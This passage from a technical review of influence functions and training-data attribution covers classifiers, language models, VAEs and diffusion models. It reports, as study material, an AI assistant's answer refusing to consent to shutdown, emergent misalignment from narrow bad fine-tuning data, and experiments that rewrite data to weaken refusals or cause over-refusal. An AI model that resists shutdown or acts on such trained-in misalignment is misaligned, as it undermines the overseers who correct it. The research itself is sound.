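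The gradient already contains the label, which makes the near-perfect 0.996 less impressive. In logistic regression, the cosine of two gradients equals the cosine of the two inputs times the cosine of the two prediction errors. An example's error is negative for its own class and positive for the others. If there are three classes and the model gives each a probability of 1/3, the error cosine is 1 for two examples with the same label and −0.5 for two with different labels. Examples from a different class are therefore at a large disadvantage before their inputs are compared.

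The labels can't help in the same way on the subclass test, where Hanawa and colleagues found that the cosine of the errors alone did no better than chance. The score of 0.753 is therefore better evidence for gradient cosine. But comparing the raw inputs scored 0.621 without using the model, so an example may look sensible only because the inputs are similar. A third test checks for this by ranking the examples again with a randomly initialised model. All the gradient scores gave rankings nearly unrelated to the original ones, as they should, while raw-input similarity necessarily gave the same ranking.

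None of these tests measures the effect of removing a training example. Adding the Hessian lowered the scores here, even though Koh and Liang needed it to find training 7s that made a test 7 harder to recognise. An accurate influence estimate can fail the class test when the example that mattered most came from another class.

### What large language models draw on

Language models' training text has no class labels to compare, so researchers first judged relevance by reading the top-ranked text. Grosse and colleagues looked, in models of two sizes, for the pretraining text that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to go on existing.

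For the 810-million-parameter model, all of the top 20 sequences shared short strings of words with the dialogue, such as "continue" and "existing", but were at best vaguely related in meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America and another about coalition politics in Israel. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequences shared few words with the dialogue but had a related theme. The first was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a ship's computer, Hal, pleads with its crew to stay. In the second, a man nearly dead of thirst in a desert meets a snake.

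Grosse and colleagues found the same shift towards abstract similarity in mathematics, programming, role-playing and text in other languages. A model's middle layers accounted for the most abstract connections, while connections in the first and last layers depended more on wording. Influence was also spread over many training sequences, which suggests that typical answers don't come from memorising a handful of passages.

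Word order was a surprising exception. A training sequence had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. Reversing the order reduced the influence to nearly zero. For a prompt that ends "the capital of France is", a text that mentions France and then Paris could therefore be influential, while one that mentions Paris first would have almost no influence, even though a person would learn the same fact from both.

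These observations are suggestive, but people can find a common theme in many sets of passages. Grosse and colleagues didn't retrain a model without the passages, and they searched only part of the pretraining data, so they may have missed more influential sequences.

### A controlled test on pretraining data

*Under the Influence*, from November 2026, replaces the reader's judgement with an experiment. It asks whether the top-ranked sentences contain the property that a model needed to learn, or only something that tends to occur with it. The experiment has three steps:

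1. Split the training corpus into sentences that contain the property and sentences that don't.
2. Train one model on everything and another without the property, and keep the test items that only the first model gets right.
3. Rank the training sentences by their influence on those items, and count how many of the top ten contain the property.

Most of the properties are grammatical. For example, English allows "The boy hurt himself" but not "The boy hurt herself". A model gets the pair right if it assigns the first sentence a higher probability. The ranking scores each training sentence by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one, so the effects of whatever the two sentences share should roughly cancel.

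The models follow the GPT-2 design and learned from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The table gives results for the largest training set. The accuracy columns show how often each model got the pairs right, where guessing gives 50%. The last three columns show the percentage of top-ten sentences that contained the property under each method, and the methods differ in how they handle the Hessian. GradSim leaves it out, TrackStar estimates it from projected gradients, and K-FAC builds it from two small matrices per layer.

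| Property | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, property removed | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

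K-FAC did best on all four properties. Many of its highly ranked sentences that lacked the full property had part of it. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" also shows a pronoun agreeing with "boy". For "anymore", some sentences had just one of the two parts, either a negation or a word like "anymore". Counting only exact matches therefore understates how relevant the highly ranked sentences are.

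The labels are also imperfect. In a hand-checked sample, only 62% of the sentences the filter labeled as the right kind of "which" question actually were that kind, and the filter missed 38% of the true ones. This makes the 50.4% in the table hard to interpret.

The results were weaker for facts. *Under the Influence* trained another model on Wikipedia and tested facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". At most 26% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both entities, with TrackStar slightly ahead of K-FAC. This is far above chance, since there were five million candidate sentences. But only 19% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned both entities, while 66% mentioned just one, such as Paris without France.

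A sentence counts as a hit only if it mentions both of a fact's entities. Sentences that mention only one count as misses, though some of them may have helped the model learn which answers are likely. Removing a fact also meant removing these sentences, unless the entity they mentioned was very common. The experiment therefore can't establish that influence functions wrongly treat a mention of Paris as evidence about France.

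It is also unclear which facts depended on the removed sentences. The full Wikipedia model got 261 facts right that the filtered model got wrong, but the filtered model got 158 right that the full model got wrong. Some of these 158 reversals probably come from random differences between the two training runs. Others may have occurred because the removed sentences included opponents. Without sentences about Warsaw, for example, a model may stop confusing it with Prague and name the Czech capital correctly. For the "there are" sentences, where the rankings worked best, 69 pairs changed in the expected direction and only one in the opposite direction.

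All three methods in *Under the Influence* scale the gradients to equal length, so they already apply the cosine remedy. This stops sentences with long gradients from dominating, but seems to introduce a bias toward very short texts. About 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." In a very short text, one matching name makes up a large share of the gradient, and scaling gives that text as much weight as a long one.

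### Is matching words a mistake?

*Under the Influence* also tried BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. For "himself" and "herself", BM25 found sentences with the right property every time, while K-FAC did so 30.3% of the time. But those sentences were identified by searching for the same words, so a word search was almost certain to find them. BM25 roughly matched K-FAC on the "which" questions and did worse than the best influence method on the other two grammatical properties and on facts.

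Word overlap with a query may be a real sign of influence. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a model for one more step on the ten texts each attribution method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of a generated sentence changed. For a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, the texts chosen by BM25, which ranks by word overlap, changed it by 57% on average. TrackStar's changed it by 8.9%, about the same as random texts (8.8%). This evidence is limited, because the test covered only 25 sentences and counted increases and decreases alike.

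The contrast is also hard to use in practice because it needs a matching incorrect sentence, which someone explaining an ordinary output rarely has. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked almost as well for "there are", "which" questions and facts. It worked much worse for "anymore" and "himself", probably because the rest of the sentence affected the ranking more than the one word that mattered.

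### Attributing a concept instead of an output

If the wording of one output distracts from the behaviour behind it, one solution is to attribute the behaviour directly. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, do this with a direction v in the space of a layer's internal values. The direction stands for a concept such as "evil", and the concept is more active when the layer's output h(z) points further along it. Their score replaces the gradient of the loss on z with the gradient of that activity. It also needs a minus sign, because the aim is to find examples that raise the activity, not examples that lower a loss:

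−(gradient of v · h(z))ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x).

A high score means that training on x should make the concept more active when the model processes z.

The researchers tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on datasets in which half the examples were bad, ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest-ranked ones and trained again. Another language model then rated how evil the answers were. On all four datasets, removing the examples ranked highest by Concept Influence lowered this rating more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. The comparison somewhat favours Concept Influence, because the direction it uses represents the same trait that the rating measures.

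One of the fine-tuned models answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and added remarks about identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions identified training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking as influential for this answer. Concept Influence identified data about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression, which is more related to the harmful behaviour than to the legal remarks.

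Concept Influence takes roughly 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, about as long as an ordinary influence function. A simpler filter, which measures only how active the concept is on each training example, takes 57 seconds. The filter sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were mistakes in school mathematics, which don't look evil. But on a real collection of assistant conversations, it gave the best results of any method. A model trained on the 5% of conversations that the filter rated safest had an evil rating of 0.8, compared with 2.3 for one trained on the full dataset, and followed instructions equally well. Kowal and colleagues therefore think gradients are most useful when harmful training data looks very different from the behaviour it causes.

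## Do proponents and opponents count as explanations?

A list of proponents and opponents can be judged as an explanation by three standards. It is faithful if its examples affected the prediction as their scores indicate. It is complete if those examples are enough to account for the prediction. It is useful if it helps a person predict what the model will do or correct its mistakes.

A list can meet one standard without the others. For the four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, including the 10 raised the loss on z = 2 by 2, so a list of only the 10 is faithful. It is not complete, because the other three numbers pulled the fit the other way. A list of every training example with its exact influence would be faithful and probably complete, but for most models nobody could use it.

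Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define a useful explanation by treating explanation as teaching. The teacher wants a person to learn something about the model, such as how it will label a certain image, and picks the examples most likely to lead the person to believe it. An explanation succeeds to the extent that it brings the person's beliefs closer to the model's real behaviour. On this view, even a faithful and complete list of proponents and opponents fails if readers draw the wrong conclusion from it. Yang and colleagues also distinguish auditors, who know the right answers and need to predict what the model will do, including its mistakes, from users who rely on the model for answers and need help getting them right.

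### What speaks for influence

The influence of a training example on a prediction is how much higher or lower the loss on that input would have been without the example, so an experiment can check a claim about it. Measuring influence requires only the loss, the training data and a way to retrain the model or estimate the effect, whereas an explanation in terms of a network's internal features first requires an account of what those features represent, which researchers often don't have. Influence is a definite quantity, although the estimates of it are sometimes good and sometimes nearly worthless.

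The other advantage is that people can read, relabel or delete a training example, which they can't do with a parameter. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) tested this on models trained with some deliberately wrong labels. For one misclassified handwritten digit, all ten of the strongest opponents had wrong labels and the ten strongest proponents were correctly labelled 9s, so anyone looking at the list would know what to fix. For a misclassified chest X-ray, only three of the ten strongest opponents had flipped labels, so relabelling all ten would have done more harm than good. Some of the others were scans with odd patterns or artefacts, which may also deserve attention.

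### Twenty copies of one fact

Each near-duplicate gets a low influence score, even when the near-duplicates together determine the output. Suppose a model learns the answer to a question from 20 identical sentences, and gives that answer a probability of (k + 0.01)/(k + 1) when the training data contains k copies. The probability is 1% with no copies and approaches 100% as copies are added. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability.

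| Copies left | Probability of the answer | Loss | Joint influence of the deleted copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.953 | 0.048 | – |
| 19 | 0.951 | 0.051 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.910 | 0.094 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.683 | 0.635 |
| 0 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 4.557 |

Each of the 20 copies has an influence of 0.0025, so their separate influences add up to 0.05, about 1% of the copies' joint influence. The answer stays more likely than all the alternatives combined until the last copy is removed.

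If the sentence had appeared only once, its influence would have been 3.92, roughly 1,600 times that of each of the 20 copies. Leave-one-out influence therefore measures how hard an example is to replace. The more sources an answer has, the less influence each one has. Here, an unrelated sentence with an influence of 0.003 would rank above all 20 copies.

One reply is to delete the whole group and measure the result, since influence is defined for groups as well as for single examples. This is right in principle, but someone still has to find the group. Exact copies are easy to find, but paraphrases and sentences that imply the same fact are much harder. Influence functions don't solve the problem either, because their estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members, which here is again about 0.05. TracIn gives credit to every copy, but it doesn't predict the effect of deletion.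 *Under the Influence* lists missed group effects among the reasons to doubt even exactly computed leave-one-out influence.

### A few examples out of millions

Even without duplicates, the top proponents may account for very little of all proponents' total effect on the loss. Suppose ten proponents each lowered the loss on an input by 0.001, and a million others each lowered it by 0.000001. The top ten then account for 0.01 of a total reduction of 1.01, or about 1%.

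It is unclear which total to use. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero, so their influence-function estimates for any input do too. For z = 2, the estimates were +1.5, +1, +0.5 and −3. A list's share of zero is undefined, so one would have to report its shares of the proponents' total and the opponents' total separately.

The usual defence of treating proponents and opponents as explanations is that no explanation lists every cause. An investigator who blames a fire on a faulty heater doesn't also list the oxygen in the room. Someone who wants to find one bad batch of data may need only a few examples from it. But Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that dividing payment among the people who wrote the training data requires finding all the sources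 that mattered, and that debugging can require this too.

A separate complaint is that an influence score applies to a whole training example and doesn't show which of its features mattered. A training photo of a deer may have pushed a classifier towards "deer" because of the antlers, the coat or the grass in the background. Someone who guesses the wrong feature will also be wrong about which other photos the model will misclassify.

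Combining influence with a method that marks parts of the input could help here. *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) draws a box around the relevant region of a test image and another around the matching region of a similar training image. In its user study, each participant saw 24 misclassified images, half of them with boxes, and was asked how far they agreed that the label was correct. That question doesn't test whether people had learned which feature the model used, so the remedy, though plausible, needs a better test.

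### Causing an answer and supporting it

People who ask where a language model's answer came from may want to know why the model gave it or whether it is true. Worledge and colleagues call the first kind of attribution contributive and the second corroborative. A source contributes to an answer if the model would have behaved differently without that source in its training data. A source corroborates an answer if it supports what the answer says, for example by containing the same words or implying the same claim.

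Their example is a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. An astronomy page with that figure supports the answer whether or not the model trained on it, and would support the same answer from any other model. Conversely, a training text that lists the diameters of several planets might have taught the model to answer in kilometres, and so contributed to the answer without supporting it.

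Worledge and colleagues also propose measuring contribution by the meaning of the output instead of the loss. By this measure, a source contributed if removing it changed the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if the answer became "3,475,000 metres", however much the loss changed. This is closer to what most people want to know, but it makes the duplicate problem worse. If 20 training pages give the moon's diameter, deleting any one of them probably wouldn't change the answer, so none of them would count as contributing, although all 20 support it.

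Confusing the two kinds of attribution leads to unfair tests. *Under the Influence* cites a study by Ruis and colleagues (2025) of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. That would be a poor result for a search engine, but the influence scores aren't necessarily wrong, because the model may have relied on other documents.

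A reader who sees influential documents listed under a medical answer may make the reverse and more dangerous mistake of taking them as evidence that the answer is correct. A false answer also has proponents, and those documents may have caused the error.

### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

To test whether influential examples caused a behaviour, researchers can change those examples and retrain the model. Some results are encouraging. According to *Under the Influence*, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns and set aside the sentences that directly contain each one. Removing the most influential of the remaining sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. In Kowal and colleagues' experiments on emergent misalignment, removing influential examples also made the models' answers less evil.

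Li and colleagues fine-tuned language models only on examples selected by influence functions. On an emotion dataset and a grammar dataset, these models did worse than models fine-tuned on examples selected by RepSim, which compares a model's internal representations. This experiment measures how well a model learns a task from the selected examples alone, which is not quite what influence estimates. An example may matter a lot because it corrects the rest of the data, even if a model would learn little from it alone.

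In the most informative comparison, Luo, Wang and colleagues (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, September 2026) tested different ways of changing the same selected training examples. They fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world. They scored each training example by its influence on 300 abstentions and took the examples at either end of the ranking, usually 2.5% of the data at a time. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the responses, and trained again with the data in the same order.

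Deletion and doubling had weak, unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Trying other weights didn't produce a steady relationship between the weight and the effect. Rewriting the responses worked much better. The models abstained more often when the new responses were abstentions and less often when they were answers. Both effects were larger than when Luo and colleagues rewrote random examples.

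They found a similar pattern for refusing harmful requests. The table gives one model's scores on HarmBench, a safety benchmark where a higher score is safer. The model scored 0.841 when trained on the unmodified data.

| Change to the selected examples | Proponents of refusal | Opponents of refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
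| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

If the influence scores were faithful, deleting proponents or doubling opponents would lower the score, and deleting opponents or doubling proponents would raise it. Only the first of these four predictions came true, and deleting random examples lowered the score even more. The differences in the top two rows may be mostly noise, but even then they wouldn't support the claim that these examples were responsible for the model's refusals.

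The large effects in the last row don't support that claim either. A rewritten response has a different gradient, so its effect is weak evidence of what the original response did. Rewriting random examples also lowered the score a great deal. The comparison with random examples does show that influence can find questions where a different response would matter, which is useful for repairing a dataset. But rewriting the proponents as refusals also made the model do worse on XSTest, which tests whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Its score fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

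One reason rewriting is so much stronger than deletion may be that it adds support for a different answer as well as removing support for the original. In the example with 20 copies, deleting ten lowers the probability of the answer only from 0.953 to 0.910, because the other ten still give the same answer. If someone instead rewrites ten copies to give a different answer, and the model counts those sentences in the denominator, the probability falls to 10.01/21, or 0.477.

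### Models whose training examples decide the answer

Another way to get faithful explanations is to build a model that makes its predictions directly from training examples. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) trains a neural network as usual, then replaces its last step with a simple classifier that works on the network's internal features. One version, k-nearest neighbours, finds the k training examples whose features are closest to the input's and predicts their most common label. These neighbours explain the prediction, and their influence doesn't have to be estimated because the prediction is computed from their labels.

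Using nearest neighbours instead changed accuracy by less than 1% for three language models on two datasets, one of toxic statements and one of sentence pairs. Another version summarises the training data as two or three clusters and predicts the label of the closest one. It also did well, but a full explanation of a prediction would have to include every example in the cluster.

Su and colleagues present this as a trade-off between three goals. A model can use many examples and show them all, which may overwhelm the reader. It can use many but show only a few, which makes the explanation incomplete. Or it can use only a few, which may lower accuracy.

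They also looked for sets of training examples whose removal would change a prediction. Nearest neighbours found one for every test input, typically with 211 examples for the toxic statements and about 78 for the sentence pairs. An existing method based on influence functions proposed a set for 90% of the sentence pairs, but removing it changed the prediction for only 0.39% of them. The method was designed for two classes and the sentence pairs have three, which weakens this evidence against influence. On the toxic statements, which have two classes, it proposed sets for only 27% of inputs, but removing them nearly always changed the prediction.

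In a nearest-neighbour model, the k neighbours are sufficient for the prediction, since the model uses nothing else, but they are often not necessary. Suppose k is 5 and an input's nearest neighbours are 20 copies of the same training sentence. The explanation then consists of five of those copies, but if they are deleted, five others replace them and the prediction stays the same. Each copy therefore has zero leave-one-out influence on the prediction, even though the model's explanations are exact.

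Wrapper Boxes are also faithful only to the new classifier. The original network may give a different answer for different reasons. The features came from training on all the data, so an example that isn't among the neighbours may still have affected which examples are, by shaping the features. Su and colleagues did not test whether the explanations help people.

### What people do with examples

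An example that resembles the input can persuade people whether or not it affected the prediction. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) ran two experiments in which a total of 349 participants rated whether a digit classifier's answers were correct, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Some participants saw the three most similar training images next to each answer, while others saw three unrelated images. For wrong answers, the similar images raised the average rating from 1.62 to 1.82 in one experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the other. For right answers they made no clear difference, and they didn't affect trust in the system as a whole.

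The effect is small and has a charitable interpretation. If a 6 looks like several training images of 0s, seeing them makes the mistake more understandable, and some participants may have given a higher rating for that reason, even though the prediction was still wrong. The result is also a reason for caution about choosing examples for their appeal. Barshan and colleagues object to showing users high-loss training examples partly because these don't inspire confidence in the model, but an explanation that inspires confidence does harm when the model is wrong.

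Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) later measured usefulness more directly in *PROTOTEX*. They built a propaganda detector that compares each sentence with learned prototypes, and explained its decisions with the training sentences closest to the most important prototypes. They collected 540 responses on 20 test sentences. Without help, people correctly judged whether a sentence was propaganda 59% of the time. With the detector's prediction and its examples, they were right 84% of the time when the detector was right and 26% when it was wrong, so they seem to have followed the detector more than they checked it.

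The same study asked people to predict the detector's decision from the examples alone. They were right 50% of the time with the detector's examples and 43.3% with random ones. This difference apparently arose because the detector's examples made people more willing to guess, without making their guesses more accurate. People said they couldn't tell in 8% of cases with the detector's examples and 23.3% with random ones. When they did answer, they were right about 54% of the time with the detector's examples and 56% with random ones.

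These studies used similar examples or prototypes instead of influence rankings. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) studied influence more directly in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*. They interviewed 10 people who work with machine learning, none of whom knew of training-data attribution, and surveyed 31 model developers. In the survey, each developer investigated one error in a bird classifier and one in a credit-scoring model, and chose what information to see about the training data.

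No developer in the survey chose to see just one training example. In 64% of cases they chose ten, the maximum allowed, often because a group gave a better overview of the error. They were divided on whether to see the effect of giving examples more weight (39%), removing them (38%) or changing their labels (23%). Their choices depended on what they thought had gone wrong, and many suspected that the training data lacked variety. Influence can't help much with that problem, because a ranking of the training data doesn't include examples that nobody collected. The survey recorded developers' preferences and didn't test whether the information they chose helped them fix the model.

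Two studies from 2026 show how hard it is to improve people's decisions by giving them more information, although neither tested training-data influence. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, gave 32 participants descriptions of whole training datasets. More detailed descriptions increased perceived trust, fairness and understanding, and participants preferred them despite the extra mental effort. But people can feel that they understand a model without being able to predict what it will do.

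*PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that matches each claim in an AI-written answer with evidence from research papers. The tool therefore identifies sources that support the answer rather than what caused the model to produce it. The 26 researchers who used it trusted the answers less than they did with ordinary citations but edited the text in much the same way. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface kept them from checking the evidence properly.

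## What does influence mean in a generative model, where there are no labels?

For a classifier, influence helps explain why an input got a particular label. A generative model learns from data without labels, so Kong and Chaudhuri ask which training examples most increased the likelihood of an input z. If the likelihood is too hard to compute, they ask which examples most reduced the loss on z.

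They begin with three simple density estimators, where the loss is the negative log-likelihood and one can work out the effect of retraining by hand.

### Neighbours and kernels

A k-nearest-neighbour density estimator gives z a high density if its k-th closest training example is nearby. Write R_k for the distance to that example, d for the number of dimensions and N for the number of training examples. The density at z is proportional to k/(N R_k^d). If one of the k nearest examples disappears, the next one out takes over as the k-th, so the influence of x on z is

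log((N − 1)/N) + d log(R_{k+1}/R_k) if x is among the k nearest, and log((N − 1)/N) otherwise.

The second value is about −1/N. It is negative because a density has to integrate to 1, so each example elsewhere takes a little probability away from z. If the training examples are 1, 2, 3 and 10, with k = 2 and z = 2.2, the 2 and the 3 each have an influence of +0.12. The 1 and the 10 each have an influence of −0.29, although the 10 is more than six times as far from z as the 1.

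A kernel density estimator puts a small bell curve on every training example and averages the curves. Let w(x) be the share of the density at z that comes from the curve on x. Then

influence of x on z = log((N − 1)/N) − log(1 − w(x)).

This is positive whenever w(x) is more than 1/N, and it grows as x gets closer to z. (One sentence in the paper describes distant examples as more influential, but the formula and the next sentence show the opposite.) For z = 2 and curves with a standard deviation of 1, the examples at 1, 2, 3 and 10 have influences of +0.03, +0.31, +0.03 and −0.29.

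In the kernel estimator, the exact copy of z is the strongest proponent. In the one-parameter model from the first section, the 1 helped z more than the copy did, because it offset the pull of the 10 on the shared mean. A kernel estimator has no shared mean, so the 10 is an opponent only because it uses up a quarter of the total probability.

### Gaussian clusters

A Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as several bell-shaped clusters, also has shared parameters. Kong and Chaudhuri assume that the clusters are far apart and that each has the same variance s² in every direction. Their formula for the influence within a cluster mixes units, because it subtracts a squared distance from a pure number. The influences would therefore depend on whether the data were measured in centimetres or inches. They should not, because changing units shifts every log-density by the same constant,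 which cancels. One term is missing a factor, which repeating the derivation restores.

Suppose the cluster that z belongs to has n of the N training examples. Let u be the offset of x from the cluster mean and v the offset of z. The loss on z is

−log(n/N) + (d/2) log(2πs²) + |v|²/(2s²).

Deleting x from the cluster has three effects, given here to first order in 1/n:

- The cluster's share of the data falls from n/N to (n − 1)/(N − 1), which raises the loss by 1/n − 1/N.
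- The mean moves by −u/n, which raises the loss by u·v/(n s²).
- The variance changes by a factor of 1 + (1/n)(1 − |u|²/(d s²)), which raises the loss by (d/2n)(1 − |u|²/(d s²))(1 − |v|²/(d s²)).

Adding them up gives

influence of x on z ≈ 1/n − 1/N + (1/2n) [d − |u − v|²/s² + |u|²|v|²/(d s⁴)].

If x is in a different cluster, only the shares change, and its influence is about −1/N. The table shows an example in two dimensions, with s = 1, n = 100, N = 600 and z offset by (1, 0) from its cluster's mean. Influences are in thousandths.

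| Position of x | Share | Mean | Variance | Total influence on z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a copy of z | +8.3 | +10 | +2.5 | +20.8 |
| (2, 0) | +8.3 | +20 | −5 | +23.3 |
| (−1, 0) | +8.3 | −10 | +2.5 | +0.8 |
| (−2, 0) | +8.3 | −20 | −5 | −16.7 |
| In another cluster | −1.7 | 0 | 0 | −1.7 |

The strongest opponent in the table is in z's own cluster, on the far side of the mean. It pulls the mean away from z and makes the cluster wider than is best for a point as central as z. Kong and Chaudhuri found it surprising that members of the same cluster could be strong opponents, and under the corrected formula this is even more common. When there are many dimensions, the mean term dominates, and its sign depends on whether x and z lie on the same side of the mean, so about half of the cluster's members are opponents of a typical z. For a 784-pixel image, their influence is typically 28/n,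 compared with 1/N for examples in other clusters. Real images don't form such tidy clusters, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

The correction also changes which examples are the strongest proponents. Kong and Chaudhuri's formula favours the nearest examples, as do the other two estimators. With the correction, the strongest proponents generally lie in the same direction from the mean as z, but farther out. In the table, the example at (2, 0) helps z more than a copy of z does.

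Self-influence also differs between the estimators. With nearest neighbours, it is highest in isolated groups of exactly k examples, where losing one member makes the k-th neighbour much more distant. With kernels, self-influence ranks examples in exactly the reverse order of density. For Gaussian clusters, it is highest far from the mean, and higher in small clusters than in large ones. Kong and Chaudhuri add that it is higher in tight clusters, but this follows from the error in units, since only the distance relative to s matters.

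### TracIn for a variational autoencoder

A VAE has no such formulas, and its exact likelihood is hard to compute, so Kong and Chaudhuri use its training loss. That loss is an average over the encoder's distribution of codes, so they must estimate it from sampled codes. They prove that the estimated influence gets arbitrarily close to the true influence with enough samples, and that the number needed grows as the inverse square of the allowed error.

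Their method, VAE-TracIn, applies TracIn's checkpoint formula to this loss. It draws 16 codes for each image, computes a gradient for each code and averages the gradients. For the decoder, this is the ordinary gradient of the reconstruction error. The encoder's parameters determine how likely each code is to be drawn, so for the encoder the method multiplies the gradient of each code's log-probability by the loss for that code. VAE-TracIn then takes the dot product of the averaged gradients for the training image and the test image, and sums the results over 30 checkpoints. Training took 1.5 million updates, so the checkpoints are 50,000 updates apart.

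Kong and Chaudhuri also tried Koh and Liang's influence function but found it inaccurate for VAEs, possibly because the Hessian-vector products were unstable. To check VAE-TracIn, they saved a checkpoint after each of the first 1,000 updates and compared the method's scores with the actual changes in loss. The correlations for the first five CIFAR-10 classes were between 0.83 and 0.93. This supports the gradient approximation over single updates, but it gives little evidence about gaps of 50,000 updates or about retraining without an example.

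As a sanity check, they measured how often a training image is its own strongest proponent, using 128 images from each dataset. On MNIST, the rate was 99% with codes of 64 numbers and 100% with codes of 128. On CIFAR-10, it was only about 60%, but it rose to an average of 99.8% when they trained a separate VAE on each class. They suggest that the VAE trained on all of CIFAR-10 fitted the data poorly.

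A good method may not need to pass this check every time. The dot product of a gradient with itself is its squared length, so another image can rank higher only if it has a longer gradient pointing in a similar direction. Scaling all gradients to equal length would therefore give a near-perfect result almost automatically. Even exact influence can fail the check. In the Gaussian cluster, an example at (2, 0) is a stronger proponent of an example at (1, 0) than the latter is of itself.

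In a harder test, Kong and Chaudhuri made 90 images by blending 75% of one training digit with 25% of a digit from another class, then checked where the two originals ranked. With codes of 128 numbers, VAE-TracIn ranked the main digit first in 47% of cases, compared with 63% for a nearest-neighbour search in the code space of a separate autoencoder. But it was better at finding the faint digit, whose median rank was 6,043 out of 60,000, compared with 13,405 for the search. The test shows that VAE-TracIn picks up partial resemblance, but not that either digit affected the loss as much as its score indicates.

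### Proponents and opponents in a VAE

On MNIST, the VAE behaves much like the Gaussian clusters. For each of 128 test digits, Kong and Chaudhuri looked at the 60 training images (0.1%) with the highest scores and the 60 with the lowest. About 82% of the proponents and about 40% of the opponents belonged to the same class as the test digit, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The opponents were also closer to the test digit in code space than the average training image was. For a test image of a 2, the opponents included other 2s with a different thickness and style.

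An opponent of a 2 in this list is often another 2 that shifts the model's representation of the digit in a different direction, so a reader who expects opponents to be images of something else will misread the list.

On CIFAR-10, the strongest proponents tended to be bright, high-contrast images with colours similar to the test image's. Their codes had an average length of 7.4, compared with 5.1 for all training images and 3.9 for the strongest opponents, which usually had very different colours. This resembles the problem that RelatIF addresses in classifiers, where examples with large gradients rank as highly influential for many inputs. The effect may also be partly real, because the strongest proponents in a Gaussian cluster do lie farther from the mean than the input. Retraining without the bright images could show whether they actually have this influence, but Kong and Chaudhuri's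 tests don't include it.

### What replaces likelihood in a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to predict noise. Each training step adds random noise to an image, at a randomly chosen level, and the loss is the squared error of the network's prediction of that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise it predicts, one step at a time. The likelihood of the finished image depends on all these steps, which makes it hard to compute and differentiate.

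*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) considers three substitutes. The first is the training loss on the image. The second is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a lower limit on the log-likelihood that combines the losses at the various noise levels with different weights. The third is the probability of the particular sequence of noisy images that led to the finished one. Using any of these changes only the gradient for z in the influence function.

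They estimate the curvature using EK-FAC with a Gauss-Newton matrix. This method had a higher linear datamodeling score than TRAK in every setting. When it used the training loss, it also scored higher than D-TRAK, a variant of TRAK by Zheng and colleagues (2024). TRAK and D-TRAK depended heavily on the choice of damping, and sometimes failed completely when the damping was too small. Choosing the damping well requires retraining many models, which influence estimates are supposed to make unnecessary.

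Retraining without the images that EK-FAC ranked highest also raised the loss on generated images more than retraining without those chosen by other methods. But Mlodozeniec and colleagues found several results that are hard to reconcile with the theory. The training loss predicted changes in the ELBO better than the ELBO itself did. Similarly, the loss at a high noise level often predicted changes at a lower level well, and sometimes better than the loss at that lower level did.

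The estimates also predicted that removing some groups of images would lower the loss on a generated image and removing others would raise it, but in practice removal mostly raised it. A linear estimate probably can't avoid this mix of signs, because the estimated influences on an input add up to zero once training has reached a minimum. It doesn't capture how a model usually gets worse overall when trained on less data.

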